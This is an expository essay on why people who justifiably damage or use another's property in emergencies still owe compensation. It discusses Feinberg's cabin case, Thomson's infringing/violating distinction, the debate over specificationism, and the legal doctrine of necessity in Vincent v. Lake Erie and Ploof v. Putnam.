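# Compensation owed for justified infringements of others' rights

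## The cabin in the blizzard and the difference between infringing and violating a right

People usually owe compensation because they did something wrong, such as driving carelessly or breaking a contract. Moral philosophers and lawyers also discuss a smaller and odder group of cases, in which people owe compensation even though they were right to use or damage someone else's property. The standard examples are emergencies in which doing so saves a life. These cases interest philosophers partly because of what they seem to show about rights. If the rescuer did nothing wrong and still has to pay, then perhaps the owner's right still existed even though it was overridden.

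The best-known example comes from a lecture by Joel Feinberg (1977), *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life*, in which he wanted to reconcile an inalienable right to life with a right to die. He needed a case in which someone justifiably acts against a right. A backpacker in high mountain country is caught in an unforeseen, life-threatening blizzard. The backpacker finds an empty cabin, locked and boarded up for the winter and clearly private property, smashes a window and climbs in. For three days, until the storm dies down, the backpacker huddles in a corner, eats the owner's food and burns the owner's wooden furniture to keep warm.

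Feinberg thinks the backpacker is justified in doing all of this but still infringes the owner's rights. Afterwards, it would be fitting for the backpacker to thank the owner and express regret for the damage. More importantly, he says, almost everyone would agree that the backpacker owes the owner compensation for the food, the window and the furniture. He compares this to repaying a debt or returning something borrowed.

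A borrower does nothing wrong by borrowing but still has to return the thing, so a debt need not arise from wrongdoing. The comparison with the backpacker is limited, though, because a borrower has the lender's consent and has agreed, at least tacitly, to return the thing. The backpacker asked nobody and promised nothing, so this debt must come from something other than an agreement.

Several details simplify the case. The backpacker could not have expected the storm and so was not reckless. The owner is away, cannot give or refuse permission, and had no part in creating the danger. Money can replace everything the owner lost.

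### Claims and the duties that match them

The cabin owner's right is what philosophers call a claim, or claim-right. The term comes from the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights*, A has a claim that B do something if and only if B has a duty to A to do it. An employee's claim to wages is the same thing as the employer's duty to the employee to pay them. A claim can also require someone not to act. The owner of a cabin has a claim against everyone else that they stay out of it, and can waive that claim by inviting someone in. If the owner had been home and let the backpacker in, the backpacker would have infringed nothing by entering.

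A duty of this kind is owed to a particular person. In *The Realm of Rights*, Judith Jarvis Thomson (1990) gives the example of a walker who has a landowner's permission to cross a field but has promised a third person to stay off it. The walker still has a duty to stay off, but owes it to the third person, not to the landowner. Similarly, if the backpacker owes a debt, it is to the cabin's owner, and even a generous gift to the mountain rescue service would not settle it.

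Feinberg's case fits Hohfeld's scheme if we separate a duty to someone from what a person ought to do once everything is considered. Without that distinction, the case can seem not to fit, because in Hohfeld's scheme a person has a privilege to do something when the person has no duty not to do it. So if the backpacker may enter the cabin, it looks as though the backpacker has no duty to stay out and the owner has no claim. Thomson illustrates the distinction by imagining that she promises a banana to each of two people and then finds only one banana. She has a duty to each of them, yet it can't be true that she ought to give a banana to both. Likewise, the backpacker's duty to the owner can persist through the storm even though, on balance, the backpacker may leave it unfulfilled. Feinberg accepts the consequence that a person may sometimes justifiably fail to do a duty.

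### Infringing, violating and two senses of "absolute"

Feinberg took the terms "infringe" and "violate" from Thomson's *Self-Defense and Rights* (1977), a lecture she gave in April 1976. If a person has a right that something be the case, anyone who makes it false infringes that right. For example, someone who punches a man in the nose infringes his right that nobody do so. A person violates a right if and only if they infringe it and act wrongly, unjustly, in doing so. Calling an act an infringement therefore leaves open whether it was wrong. A burglar and the backpacker who each smash the cabin window infringe the same right, but only the burglar violates it.

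Thomson later used the same distinction to define the verb "to wrong". In *The Realm of Rights*, she says that one person wrongs another only when he violates the other's claim, so on her usage the backpacker does not wrong the owner. Other writers use the word more broadly and say that anyone who fails to do what a claim requires has wronged its holder. Some apparent disagreements about these cases are only differences in how writers use the word.

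Thomson used this distinction to define the view she opposed, that rights are "absolute", meaning that every infringing of a right is a violating of it. Someone who holds that view and also thinks the backpacker acted permissibly has to conclude that the owner had no right against this break-in. In Thomson's own counterexample, a rescuer breaks into a locked freezer full of steak while its rich owner is away for the weekend, to feed a child who will otherwise die of protein deficiency. Thomson argues that the owner's right must have survived, since the rescuer has to pay for the freezer and the steak.

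Feinberg uses "absolute" differently, for a right that its holder keeps in all possible circumstances and that always remains fully effective as a ground for other people's duties. The cabin owner's right is not absolute in Thomson's sense, because the backpacker infringes it without acting wrongly. It might still be absolute in Feinberg's sense, because nothing in the story requires the right to lapse when the blizzard starts. Feinberg was interested in rights that never go away but that people may sometimes act against. He calls such an act a "justified injustice", adding "as it were". He needs the hedge because, on Thomson's definitions, an infringement that is not wrong is not unjust either.

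### Justified or only excused

Someone might accept this terminology but deny that it fits the cabin. Perhaps the backpacker did act wrongly, and we don't blame people for breaking windows when they are freezing to death. The backpacker would then have an excuse but no justification. A justification is a reason why an act was not wrong, while an excuse is a reason not to blame someone for an act that was wrong. The distinction matters because if the backpacker acted wrongly, the payment looks like ordinary redress for a wrong, and most of the puzzle disappears.

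Thomson, in *Some Ruminations on Rights* (1977), answers this objection with another emergency. A child will soon die without a drug, and the only supply available in time is in a locked box on its owner's back porch. The owner is out of town and cannot be reached, so the rescuers break the box open and give the child the drug. Thomson holds that they infringe several of the owner's rights but violate none.

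Thomson offers two reasons for thinking that the rescuers are more than excused. First, if an act is wrong but excusable, the person ought not to have done it, yet a bystander who told the rescuers that they ought not to go ahead would be saying something false. Thomson offers this test "without great confidence". Second, nobody thinks the rescuers deserve blame, and anyone who calls their act wrong has to explain why they don't. When an excuse is genuine, there is always such an explanation. A man who smashes the box in a rage that its owner provoked acts wrongly, but the provocation excuses him. Other people are excused because they are frantic with worry or don't fully realise what they are doing. Thomson removes every such explanation from the rescuers' case. The child is not their own, and they can break in calmly, having weighed all the considerations. The obvious remaining explanation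 is that they did nothing wrong.

This argument is the stronger of the two, and it works better for the drug than it would for the cabin. We excuse people who act in terror of freezing to death, so we can't determine from Feinberg's case alone whether the backpacker's act was right or merely forgivable.

Thomson limits this permission. In a variation, the rescuers reach the owner by telephone, and the owner refuses. If the box and the drug are of little value to the owner, Thomson thinks the rescuers may take the drug anyway, because refusing would be indecent. If they are of immense value to the owner, and for no morally suspect reason, she thinks the rescuers must hold back, though she admits to considerable sympathy for the opposite view. The same applies in the original case, unless the rescuers have reason to think the absent owner would agree.

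Philosophers still disagree about where justification ends and excuse begins. Edwards (2025), in *Justification as Excuse Plus*, proposes that a person is justified only if there is an undefeated reason for the act and the person would have had an excuse without that reason. Thomson's rescuers would presumably meet the second condition, since good evidence of a dying child would excuse them if there turned out to be no such child. *Being Fully Excused* argues that ignorance, duress and compulsion, which philosophers usually class as excuses, bear directly on whether an act is permissible. If so, the duress of a blizzard might be one reason why breaking into the cabin was not wrong.

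### What counts as compensation

In the cabin case, compensation is a payment or other transfer owed to a particular person to make good a loss. Gardner (2012), in *Punishment and Compensation*, says it aims to put people back, as far as possible, where they would have been without the misfortune. Hayenhjelm, in *Compensation as Moral Repair and as Moral Justification for Risks*, discusses two well-known definitions of *full* compensation. For the philosopher Robert Nozick, it leaves the victim no worse off with the harm and the payment than with neither. Robert Goodin, a political theorist, calls it "a full and perfect equivalent" for the thing lost, so a larger payment overcompensates and a smaller one undercompensates. Either definition is fairly easy to satisfy for the cabin's owner, who needs a new window, a full larder and furniture as good as the old.

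Gardner counts an insurance company's payout after a fire as compensation, even though the company had nothing to do with the fire. He reserves the word "reparation" for compensation from, or on behalf of, the person who caused the loss. If the owner's own insurer paid for the window, the owner would be compensated without the backpacker having made reparation. The backpacker in Feinberg's story owes reparation, although most people who write about the story just say "compensation". Thomson avoided the word "compensation" in the locked-box paper because she doubted that the rescuers must always cover the whole cost.

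A kind neighbour might give the owner as much money for the furniture as the backpacker would. If neither paid, the owner would have a complaint against the backpacker but not against the neighbour. Feinberg insists that an owner without a right might deserve sympathy or charity, but that these are different from compensation.

Unlike punishment, which aims to make a wrongdoer suffer or go without, compensation causes the payer discomfort only incidentally. Gardner tests this distinction with liability insurance. If an insurer pays the backpacker's bill, the owner still gets everything compensation is meant to provide, but a criminal's fine fails as punishment if an insurer pays it. Compensation also differs from giving up a gain. Gardner imagines a thief who wins a lucrative bet by stealing a car. Giving the car's owner the winnings would not be compensation, because the owner never lost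 that money. Likewise, the backpacker owes compensation for the owner's lost chairs, not for having survived.

Apology is harder to separate from compensation, because people often apologise by paying. Hayenhjelm distinguishes "apologetic" compensation, which uses money, goods or services to express regret and apology, from compensation that only restores a loss. Someone who steals a bicycle and then buys the victim a new one has restored the loss but has not addressed the theft, unless the new bicycle is also given as an apology. In the cabin case there is no theft to address, so compensation that only restores the loss should be enough.

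Feinberg wants the backpacker to express regret, but regret is less than remorse. In *The Realm of Rights*, Thomson discusses promises that people cannot keep. She says remorse and guilt are clearly appropriate if the promise-breaker was at fault, neglected a chance to negotiate a release beforehand, or can compensate for the loss and doesn't. Applied to the cabin case, her last condition means that a backpacker who goes home and ignores the bill has something to feel guilty about, even though the break-in was blameless.

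### The compensation thesis

Many philosophers have accepted a general principle that fits the cabin case, which Spafford (2025), in *Rights Infringement, Compensation, and Luck Egalitarianism*, calls the compensation thesis. When one person infringes another's claim and so imposes a cost on the claim's holder, the infringer acquires a unique duty to compensate them for at least part of that cost. The duty is unique in that nobody else acquires a similar duty, so someone who believed only that a community fund should compensate unlucky cabin owners would not hold the thesis.

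The principle applies far beyond the blizzard case, because any infringement creates a duty to compensate, whether or not anyone was at fault. Spafford gives the example of a computer glitch that sends an email in someone's name, permitting an act. The recipient reasonably believes the email and does the act, causing the supposed sender a great loss. Because the supposed sender never consented, the recipient has infringed a claim and, under the principle, owes compensation. Spafford thinks this is unfair and rejects the principle. He counts Feinberg among its supporters and says Thomson accepts it with exceptions, including one for people who infringe a claim blamelessly.

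A reader can agree with Feinberg about the cabin and still doubt the thesis. Specificationists, who think that rights have built-in exceptions, deny that the owner had any claim against a person in mortal danger. If they also think that the backpacker should pay, they need some other ground for the debt. Supporters of the thesis must explain what a person who acted rightly is putting right, which is much harder than explaining why a wrongdoer should put things right. The words "at least part" leave the amount open, from a token sum to the full cost.

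Risk is also a difficulty, because the thesis as Spafford states it applies once someone has imposed a cost. Suppose a second hiker is asleep in the cabin's loft, and the backpacker's fire nearly burns the cabin down before it dies out by itself. The hiker wakes up unhurt and has lost nothing. It is not clear whether the backpacker owes the hiker anything for the danger.

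## Whether the debt proves that a right was infringed

Specificationists and their opponents can agree about everything the backpacker should do during and after the storm, but they disagree about whether the owner's right covered the break-in. Reading the deed to the cabin won't settle this, because it neither lists an exception for blizzards nor rules one out. Thomson and Feinberg therefore looked for evidence in the debt that remains after the emergency.

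### The argument from the steak

Before breaking into the freezer to feed the dying child, Thomson's rescuer telephones to ask whether the owner will lend or sell a steak, but the answering service doesn't know where the owner has gone. Afterwards the rescuer has to pay for the damage and replace the steak or pay for it. Thomson's argument can be set out in five lines:

1. The rescuer owes the owner compensation.
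2. If the owner had had no right that the rescuer leave the freezer and the steak alone, the rescuer would owe no compensation.
3. Therefore the owner had that right, and the rescuer infringed it.
4. The rescuer acted permissibly.
5. Therefore people can infringe a right without acting wrongly.

The reasoning is valid, so a critic has to reject a premise. Hardly anyone in this debate denies that the rescuer may feed the child. Some philosophers doubt that the rescuer has to pay, but most of the dispute is about the general claim behind line 2, that people owe compensation only if they have infringed a right. Thomson thought the debt showed "conclusively" that the rescuer had infringed a right of the owner's. Shafer-Landau, in *Specifying Absolute Rights* (1995), calls the general claim the infringement thesis and rejects it.

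The infringement thesis is easy to confuse with the compensation thesis. According to the compensation thesis, whoever infringes a right and causes a loss owes something for it, whereas the infringement thesis is that whoever owes compensation has infringed a right. Either could be true without the other. Even if every infringement that caused a loss created a debt, some debts could arise without an infringement. Spafford writes that philosophers who treat the backpacker's debt as evidence of an infringed claim presuppose the compensation thesis, but Thomson's argument doesn't depend on it. Someone who agreed with Spafford that blameless infringers sometimes owe nothing could still hold that people who do owe compensation have infringed a right. The compensation thesis matters more if the argument is only an inference to the best explanation, because an infringement is a poor explanation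 of a debt if infringements often create none.

Thomson didn't expect every infringement to leave a debt. In one of her cases, a trolley's brakes have failed, and the driver can save five people on the track only by turning onto a side track, where the trolley will kill one. She thinks the driver may turn and needn't compensate the dead person's heirs. She says that such a case lacks one possible ground for thinking that the driver infringed a right, but she does not conclude that the person killed had no right to life.

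Feinberg makes the same argument about the cabin in slightly weaker words, saying that without an infringed right the backpacker "could hardly have a duty" to compensate the owner. He is arguing against specificationists, who say that the owner's right, fully spelled out, never covered emergencies. He is also arguing against those who follow the philosopher William Frankena and say that the owner had only a *prima facie* right, a standing presumption in the owner's favour, which the blizzard overturned. Feinberg grants that people can hold either view, but only by giving up the way most of us understand property rights. The debt is better evidence against specificationism than against Frankena's view. On Frankena's view, the presumption still existed during the storm, even though the backpacker's need outweighed it, and perhaps the debt comes from that presumption.

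### Rights with exceptions built in

Thomson distinguished two ways of building exceptions into a right. A *moral* specificationist says that the steak's owner has only a right that nobody *wrongly* take the steak. A *factual* specificationist lists the circumstances instead, so the owner has a right that nobody take the steak unless a child with them will die without it. On both views, someone who takes the steak to save the child infringes no right of the owner's.

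Thomson once accepted moral specification herself, but she later objected that it leaves rights unable to explain anything. Suppose an attacker drives a tank at a man who can save himself only by blowing it up, and someone asks why the man may kill the attacker. The moral specificationist answers that the attacker has only a right not to be killed wrongly, and that this killing isn't wrong. Thomson doesn't object to all circular explanations, but she finds this circle "too small", since the answer amounts to saying that the killing isn't wrong because it isn't wrong.

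A factual specificationist would say that the attacker's right has an exception for people who are trying to kill someone, when the intended victim has every reason to think that killing them is the only way to survive. But the victim may also shoot if the attacker is hallucinating and believes that he is defending his own family, and presumably even if the attacker has strapped a baby to the front of the tank, although the baby isn't trying to kill anyone. The trolley driver needs yet another exception. Thomson asks whether anybody knows what right would be left after all these exceptions. She also finds the account circular. The specificationist seems to decide first that a killing is permissible and then write an exception to allow it, so the resulting right can't explain why the killing was permissible.

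Feinberg adds that a full statement of the right to life would fill at least a book. People who believe in that right would disagree about what the statement should say on abortion, capital punishment and much else. So a factual specificationist who says that rights are absolute must admit that nobody knows exactly what those rights are.

Shafer-Landau defends factual specification against these objections. He accepts that nobody has written out a right in full and that perhaps nobody could. But he argues that a right can exist even if no one knows its whole content, and that people often know enough of it to settle the case in front of them. He also denies that specificationists must decide each case before they draft the exception. They might start with a few general exceptions, such as one for people in mortal danger. That exception and the fact of the blizzard together imply that the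 backpacker may go in. Moral principles usually explain particular verdicts in this way. A surprising case may force specificationists to revise their list, but moral theorists of every kind revise their principles when they meet hard cases.

His best reply is that Thomson has the same problem. To say when someone may infringe a right, she has to weigh the same considerations that a specificationist weighs in drafting an exception. Thomson had already noticed this difficulty in the same lecture, where she examines the idea that the attacker keeps his right but it is overridden. If "overridden" only means that the victim may infringe the right, she says, the word explains nothing. Adding that the victim has a more stringent right doesn't help unless there is an independent way to tell which right is more stringent, and she doesn't offer one. The charge of circularity therefore gives no reason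 to prefer her view to factual specification. It still counts against moral specification, whose definition is itself circular.

Shafer-Landau argues that treating the backpacker's act as a justified infringement leads to a contradiction. If the owner has an exclusive right to the cabin, everyone else has a duty not to use it without permission, and if they have that duty, using it without permission is impermissible. Yet the backpacker may use it. Shafer-Landau avoids the contradiction by replacing the exclusive right with a narrower one that nobody may ever infringe. He complains that infringement theorists haven't said which step they reject. But Feinberg rejected the step from duty to impermissibility in his lecture on the cabin, where he said that a person may on occasion justifiably fail to do a duty. Shafer-Landau would answer that a full duty not to do something just means that doing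 it is forbidden. If so, Feinberg has misused the word "duty", but a definition can't show whether the backpacker's debt depends on the owner's right still holding during the storm.

### Whether people can owe compensation without infringing a right

Shafer-Landau offers a counterexample to the infringement thesis. A driver who fills up at a petrol station must compensate the owner but has infringed none of the owner's rights. Soriano, in *Resolving Conflicts of Rights*, replies that the example is irrelevant because Thomson holds only that infringements call for compensation, not that compensation is owed only for infringements. This defence concedes too much, because the freezer argument infers from the debt that a right was infringed, and a clear case of compensation owed without infringement would refute its second line.

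The petrol station isn't a clear case, though. The driver's debt comes from buying petrol at a posted price. The station's owner offered the petrol on those terms and has suffered no loss that anyone needs to compensate. The backpacker didn't agree to a sale. Thomson could limit the infringement thesis to people who impose a loss on someone without their consent and then owe them for it, and the freezer argument would work just as well.

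Many losses of that sort create no debt. Someone who opens a better bakery across the road may ruin the old baker and owe nothing, and the usual explanation is that the old baker had no right to keep the customers. That gives the restricted thesis some support, but the bakery also differs from the cabin in that the new baker uses nothing that belongs to the old one. Steel (2026), in *Compensation for Permissible Harm*, proposes that compensation is fair payment for an exceptional permission to use another person's resources in a way that causes harm. Shafer-Landau mentions a utilitarian explanation, which he doesn't endorse, that things would go badly if people could take others' possessions without asking or paying. If one of these explanations is right, the rescuer owes for the steak even though the owner had no right against the taking. Thomson doesn't rule them out. She asks why the rescuer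 would owe anything if the owner had no right, and treats the question as if it had no answer.

Shafer-Landau also argues that infringing a right is not enough to create a debt. Suppose someone has to run across a lawn to save a child drowning in the garden next door. On Thomson's view the runner infringes a right of the lawn's owner, but surely the runner owes the owner nothing. Thomson had already discussed a similar case in *The Realm of Rights*, in which a man must cross a neighbour's land to get his sick child to hospital. If the way lies across a meadow and he does no harm, he may simply cross, though he would do well to mention it later. If he has to ruin plantings central to the neighbour's livelihood, he ought to ask first if there is time, and otherwise pay for at least some of the damage. He owes nothing for crossing the meadow because the neighbour has lost nothing.

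Shafer-Landau anticipates this reply and argues that once infringement theorists appeal to something besides the infringement, specificationists may appeal to it as well. They may, but a debt might require both an infringed right and a loss. A case in which a right is infringed and nothing is owed therefore doesn't show that a debt can arise without an infringement.

### Montague, Davis and Westen

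Phillip Montague opened an exchange in *Philosophy and Public Affairs* in 1984 and 1985 that was partly about whether the rescuer owes anything at all. Shafer-Landau cites him as a source of doubt about the debt. Nancy Davis replied in *Rights, permission, and compensation* (1985), and Peter Westen also wrote a comment. Spafford reports that Davis worried that, without compensation, the holder of a right would unfairly bear the cost of its infringement. Montague answered that the person who infringes a right and the person who benefits may be different people.

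The freezer is a case of this kind, since the child gains everything from the break-in and the rescuer gains nothing. If it would be unfair for the owner to bear the cost, it might be just as fair for the child's parents to pay as for the rescuer, or for several people to share the bill. So Davis's point is a good reason to think that someone should pay the owner, but not that it should be the rescuer. The debt looks more obvious in the cabin case because the backpacker both infringes the right and benefits. But this also makes the case worse evidence about rights, because the backpacker may owe the money only for having benefited.

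Thomson later conceded part of this. She thinks that, other things being equal, the man has no business making the neighbour pay when the sick child is his own. When the child is someone else's, she thinks the neighbour should probably contribute, though it can't be right that people may make others bear the full cost of their altruism. The philosopher Philippa Foot went further, holding that someone who misses an appointment to help the victim of an accident may say sorry, in the sense of expressing regret, but certainly doesn't have to make restitution. Thomson calls this "remarkably cavalier", although she allows that a missed appointment usually causes the other person only some inconvenience. Readers who agree with Foot will reject the first premise of the freezer argument.

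According to Thomson, Westen quotes the jurist Glanville Williams, who wrote that a person who takes another's property to save his own life has a defence against larceny but is still liable to the owner in tort, the law of civil wrongs. Westen treats such a taking as an infringement of the owner's property rights that is not a crime. Thomson says the same of *Vincent v. Lake Erie* (1910), in which a shipowner had to pay for damage to a dock after sensibly keeping a ship tied up there in a storm. But a court could order payment whether the dock's owner had a right that the ship leave or only a right to be paid if it stayed.

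In 1988 Montague also criticised specificationists, arguing that if the rescuer has infringed no right, there is nothing to regret, explain or apologise for. Montague holds that the freezer's owner had a prima facie right. Shafer-Landau replies that the owner's interests still matter even if they fall short of a right. They count when people work out what the right covers, and when they are outweighed they can still be reasons for regret or payment. He says they then play exactly the same role as Montague's overridden prima facie rights.

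That answers Montague, but it makes the two views hard to tell apart. It also doesn't explain why the owner can demand payment from one person in particular, as a right against that person would. The owner's interest in having a freezer would suffer just as much if a falling tree crushed it, but then no one would owe the owner compensation.

### Two customers and one hundred widgets

In 1990 Thomson offered evidence that claims survive, and this evidence doesn't depend on a later payment. A manufacturer contracts to deliver 100 widgets to C company next Friday, and then contracts to deliver another 100 to D company that Friday. A supplier lets the manufacturer down, so it can make only 100 widgets by then. The manufacturer is not at fault. Without its widgets, C will lose $1,000 and D will lose $800.

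Thomson thinks that the manufacturer must warn both companies, so that they can try to reduce their losses, and must try to buy a release from one of them. Neither company has to give a release for nothing, though neither should ask an extortionate price. D stands to lose less, so it will probably accept a lower price. If D accepts $800, D is no worse off, C gets its widgets, and the manufacturer bears the cost of being unable to keep both contracts. The manufacturer may instead buy a release from C, perhaps for $1,000, and supply D. If there is no time to negotiate, the manufacturer may deliver to C, whose contract came first and whose loss would be greater, but must then cover at least part of D's loss.

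Someone who thinks that all claims are absolute has to deny that both companies had a claim to the widgets, since the manufacturer can't be required to deliver 200. Thomson considers three ways to do this. The first is to deny that promises ever create claims, which she finds very implausible because people would have no reason to rely on promises that didn't bind anybody. The second makes the claim's existence conditional, so that D has a claim to the widgets if and only if the manufacturer ought to deliver them to D. The third puts the condition inside the claim, so that D has a claim that the manufacturer deliver-if-and-only-if-it-ought-to. Spafford finds both kinds of condition among specificationists about property. The owner's claim against the hiker may contain an exception for mortal danger, or it may not exist at all when the hiker's life is in danger.

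On all three views, if the manufacturer ought to supply C, then D has no claim to any widgets on Friday, and so no claim to release. The manufacturer could work out which company has the better case and ignore the other. Thomson thinks this is plainly wrong, and that the simplest account is that each company had a claim to 100 widgets.

The example is a bigger problem for specificationists than she suggests. Before the negotiations begin, neither delivery is required, because the manufacturer may buy out either company. Someone who ties each company's claim to what the manufacturer ought to deliver to it would have to say that neither company has a claim to delivery yet. But if the manufacturer closed the factory for the week without telling them, both companies would have a complaint.

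Thomson blames the appeal of absolute claims on what she calls the Simplifying Idea, that a moral consideration has force only if it settles what somebody ought to do. If that were true, a contract that the manufacturer is permitted to break would have no force, and D would be in the same position as a company that had never signed one.

The duty to seek a release is separate evidence of a right because it applies before anyone has lost anything. The rival explanations of the debt depend on a loss, a benefit or the use of someone's property, none of which has occurred when the manufacturer calls D. Even if Foot is right that blameless people never have to make restitution, the manufacturer would still have to call. Only someone who has a claim can release another person from it, so a passer-by could not release the manufacturer from the obligation to D. The rescuer in the freezer case also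 telephones first, although Thomson drew no conclusion from the call in 1976.

The widget case is a limited comparison because it involves a contract. Thomson describes promising as a "liability-shouldering" device. People who promise invite others to rely on them and take responsibility for making sure that those who do so don't lose by it. The backpacker did not invite the cabin's owner to rely on him in this way. The man with the sick child is a better comparison, since he ought to ask before ruining the plantings even though he promised his neighbour nothing.

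A specificationist could also include the telephone call in the exception, saying that nobody may take the steak unless a child will die without it and nobody can reach the owner. That would explain why the rescuer has to call, but not why the owner's answer changes what the rescuer owes. If the owner says "Take it, and don't worry about the money", the rescuer no longer owes anything, so the owner must have had some claim to give up. The specificationist would naturally reply that it was a claim to payment.

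### Stay out or pay

This reply leads to a compromise. Perhaps the cabin's owner only ever had a right that people either stay out, get permission or pay for the damage. A backpacker who pays then infringes no right, but one who ignores the bill violates the owner's right. The compromise explains the debt and the point of asking beforehand without assuming that rights can be permissibly infringed. Thomson finds a proposal of this kind in the legal scholar Robert Keeton's article *Conditional Fault in the Law of Torts* (1959), which applied it to the *Vincent* case. On such a reading, the shipowner did nothing wrong by staying at the dock, but would have done wrong by staying and refusing to pay. Shafer-Landau considers a right of the same form for the petrol station, that nobody take the petrol without paying.

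Thomson objects that this proposal makes too much of the need to seek a release or to compensate, which the earlier proposals ignored. Other things being equal, someone who has promised to do something ought to do it, and it isn't good enough to break the promise and cover the losses. The compromise in effect treats payment as an acceptable substitute for doing one's duty. A rich hiker might break into the cabin on a sunny afternoon, burn the chairs for fun and leave enough cash to replace them. The hiker would have done everything that a stay-out-or-pay right requires, but the chairs weren't for sale, and the owner would have every reason to be angry.

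The specificationist can repair the proposal by adding an exception for emergencies. People must then stay out unless they have permission or are in mortal danger, and those who enter because of the danger must pay. The rich hiker now violates the owner's right, but the backpacker doesn't. Thomson sees that this repair is possible, and replies only by asking whether making all claims absolute wasn't meant to simplify the theory of rights.

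The repaired right has a more serious problem if payment is a condition of entry. If only people who pay may enter, and nobody may ever infringe a right, then a backpacker who will never have any money must freeze to death outside a cabin that a rich one may use. To avoid this, the specificationist has to say that anyone in mortal danger may enter, and that the owner has a further right that whoever enters pay for the damage when able.

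This version gives acceptable verdicts about both hikers, and Thomson's argument does not refute it, but it does not explain why the owner has a right to payment. If the owner has that right because the backpacker took something the owner was entitled to keep, then the specificationist has reintroduced the owner's right against the break-in under another description. The right to payment might instead rest on fairness or on the benefit to the backpacker, but then the specificationist needs an account of fairness or benefit that does not rely on the right against the break-in.

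### What survives of the inference

Thomson's claims for the argument became more modest. In 1976 she said that the debt showed conclusively that the rescuer had infringed a right. By 1990 she was saying that surviving claims are the simplest way to account for both the duty to seek a release and the duty to compensate. The later wording is the defensible one because it makes the argument an inference to the best explanation, which a better account of the debt could overturn. The legal philosopher John Oberdiek argued in 2004 that Thomson's case for distinguishing infringing from violating fails altogether. Andrew Botterell defended the distinction against him, and Oberdiek replied in 2008 that he still saw no need for it.

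The debt counts against the simplest kind of specificationism, which holds that the owner has no claim of any kind against the backpacker in the blizzard. If the backpacker in particular owes the owner in particular, the owner must have had some standing that a stranger lacked. That standing could be a right that the backpacker infringed, as Thomson and Feinberg think, a prima facie right that gave way, as Montague thinks, or a separate right to payment. Thomson's account has the advantage that a single right explains why the backpacker should have asked if anyone had been there to ask, why the backpacker has to pay, and why the money goes to the owner.

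The absence of a debt also does not prove that no right was infringed. A philosopher who agreed with Foot that the backpacker owes nothing would lose this evidence for the owner's right, but would not have shown that the right had lapsed. In Thomson's trolley case, the driver owes the heirs nothing, but Thomson thinks we can still say that the person on the side track had a right to life and that the driver infringed it.

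## What the law requires of people who damage property in an emergency

Courts were deciding cases like Feinberg's cabin for centuries before he described it. They use the doctrine of necessity, which has a private and a public form. Private necessity lets a person use or damage someone else's property in an emergency to protect a private interest, such as their own life or goods. Public necessity lets people, usually officials, take or destroy property to avert a danger to the community. In American law, people who rely on private necessity mostly have to pay for the damage, and those who rely on public necessity generally don't, although there are many exceptions (Cohan, 2007, *Private and Public Necessity and the Violation of Property Rights*).

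### The steamship and the dock

The best-known private case is *Vincent v. Lake Erie*, which Thomson cited. On 27 November 1905, the steamship Reynolds was unloading at a dock in Duluth, Minnesota, when a storm began. By the time the crew finished unloading at about ten that night, the wind had reached fifty miles an hour and was still rising. The crew signalled for a tug, but none could come. They kept the ship tied to the dock and replaced any rope that chafed or broke, sometimes with a larger one. The wind and waves kept throwing the ship against the dock, causing damage that a jury put at $500.

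The dock's owners argued that the crew had been careless. One witness, who had not been in Duluth that night, testified that the crew could have moved the ship into a slip, and that at worst it would have blown ashore on a soft, muddy bank. O'Brien (1910) wrote for the majority of the Supreme Court of Minnesota in *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co*. He held that the crew only had to act with ordinary prudence and had shown "good judgment and prudent seamanship", but that the shipowner still had to pay.

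O'Brien distinguishes damage done by accident from damage done by choice. The owner of the Reynolds would have owed nothing, he says, if the ship had lost power in the harbour and the storm had thrown it against the dock, or if the ropes had parted without anyone's negligence and the ship had drifted into another boat. But this crew saved the ship by holding it, "deliberately and by their direct efforts", where it would damage the dock. O'Brien compares the crew to a starving man, who may take the food he needs without moral guilt but should pay for it once he is able. Similarly, he says, if the crew had taken a valuable cable lying on the dock to moor the ship more securely, the cable's owner could recover its value even if taking it was justifiable.

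The cable is the better comparison, because the crew used the dock for the same purpose, to hold the ship in place.

Two judges dissented. Judge Lewis argued that the ship was lawfully at the dock under a contract, and that if the master could not safely leave, the damage was an inevitable accident. He took the majority to admit that the shipowner would have owed nothing if the first ropes had held, or if the master had used stronger ones from the start, and he thought it odd that replacing a rope should make the owner liable. In his view, anyone who builds a dock and contracts with ships to moor there takes the risk of storm damage.

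However, the majority never made that admission. In both of O'Brien's examples of blameless damage, nobody was holding the ship against the thing it hit. A crew that chose to stay and whose ropes happened to hold would also have been saving the ship at the dock owner's expense. Lewis's point about the contract is harder to answer, since the parties could have agreed in advance who would pay for storm damage. But it doesn't apply to the backpacker, who had no contract with the cabin's owner.

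### What the owner may not do

Two years before *Vincent*, in which dock owners sought money for a ship's stay, the Supreme Court of Vermont considered a case against a dock owner who wouldn't let a boat stay. Sylvester Ploof alleged that he was sailing a sloop on Lake Champlain with his wife and two children when a violent storm arose. He said he tied up at a dock on Henry Putnam's island to save his family and the boat, but Putnam's servant untied the sloop. The storm then drove it ashore, destroying it and injuring the family.

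Putnam replied that even if all this was true, Ploof had no legal claim. In *Sylvester A. Ploof v. Henry W. Putnam*, Munson (1908) rejected that argument and allowed the suit to go ahead. He cited earlier decisions in which necessity had made lawful an act that would otherwise have been a trespass. A traveller who finds the highway suddenly blocked may cross neighbouring land. A man who walked onto someone else's beach to rescue a stray boat for its owner was not a trespasser. Munson added that the doctrine applies "with special force to the preservation of human life".

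Nobody in *Ploof* asked for the cost of repairing the dock, so the Vermont court did not decide whether a sailor in Ploof's position would have to pay for damage. In *Vincent*, O'Brien said that if the sloop had stayed and damaged the dock, its owner would have been liable. Together, the two opinions suggest that a property owner has to let a stranger in danger stay but can recover the cost of any damage afterwards.

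### The rule in the Restatements

The American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, lawyers and scholars, made that combination a general rule in its *Restatements of Torts*. These summaries of American common law are not binding in themselves, but courts often follow them. Under section 197 of the second *Restatement* (1965), which Cohan reproduces, a person may enter or remain on another's land if it is, or reasonably appears to be, necessary to prevent serious harm to that person, to someone else or to either's property. Someone who enters for their own benefit or a third person's must pay for any harm they do there, unless the landowner's wrongdoing or negligence caused the danger. Section 263 has a similar rule for movable property.

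Lawyers call this an "incomplete privilege", because the person who enters is not a trespasser but still has to pay for the damage. Not being a trespasser matters even when there is no damage to pay for. In a Massachusetts case that Cohan describes, a girl ran across a field to escape a large dog, and another dog, belonging to the landowner, attacked her. State law made dog owners liable without fault, but not to trespassers. The court relied on section 197 to hold that she was not trespassing, so she could recover damages.

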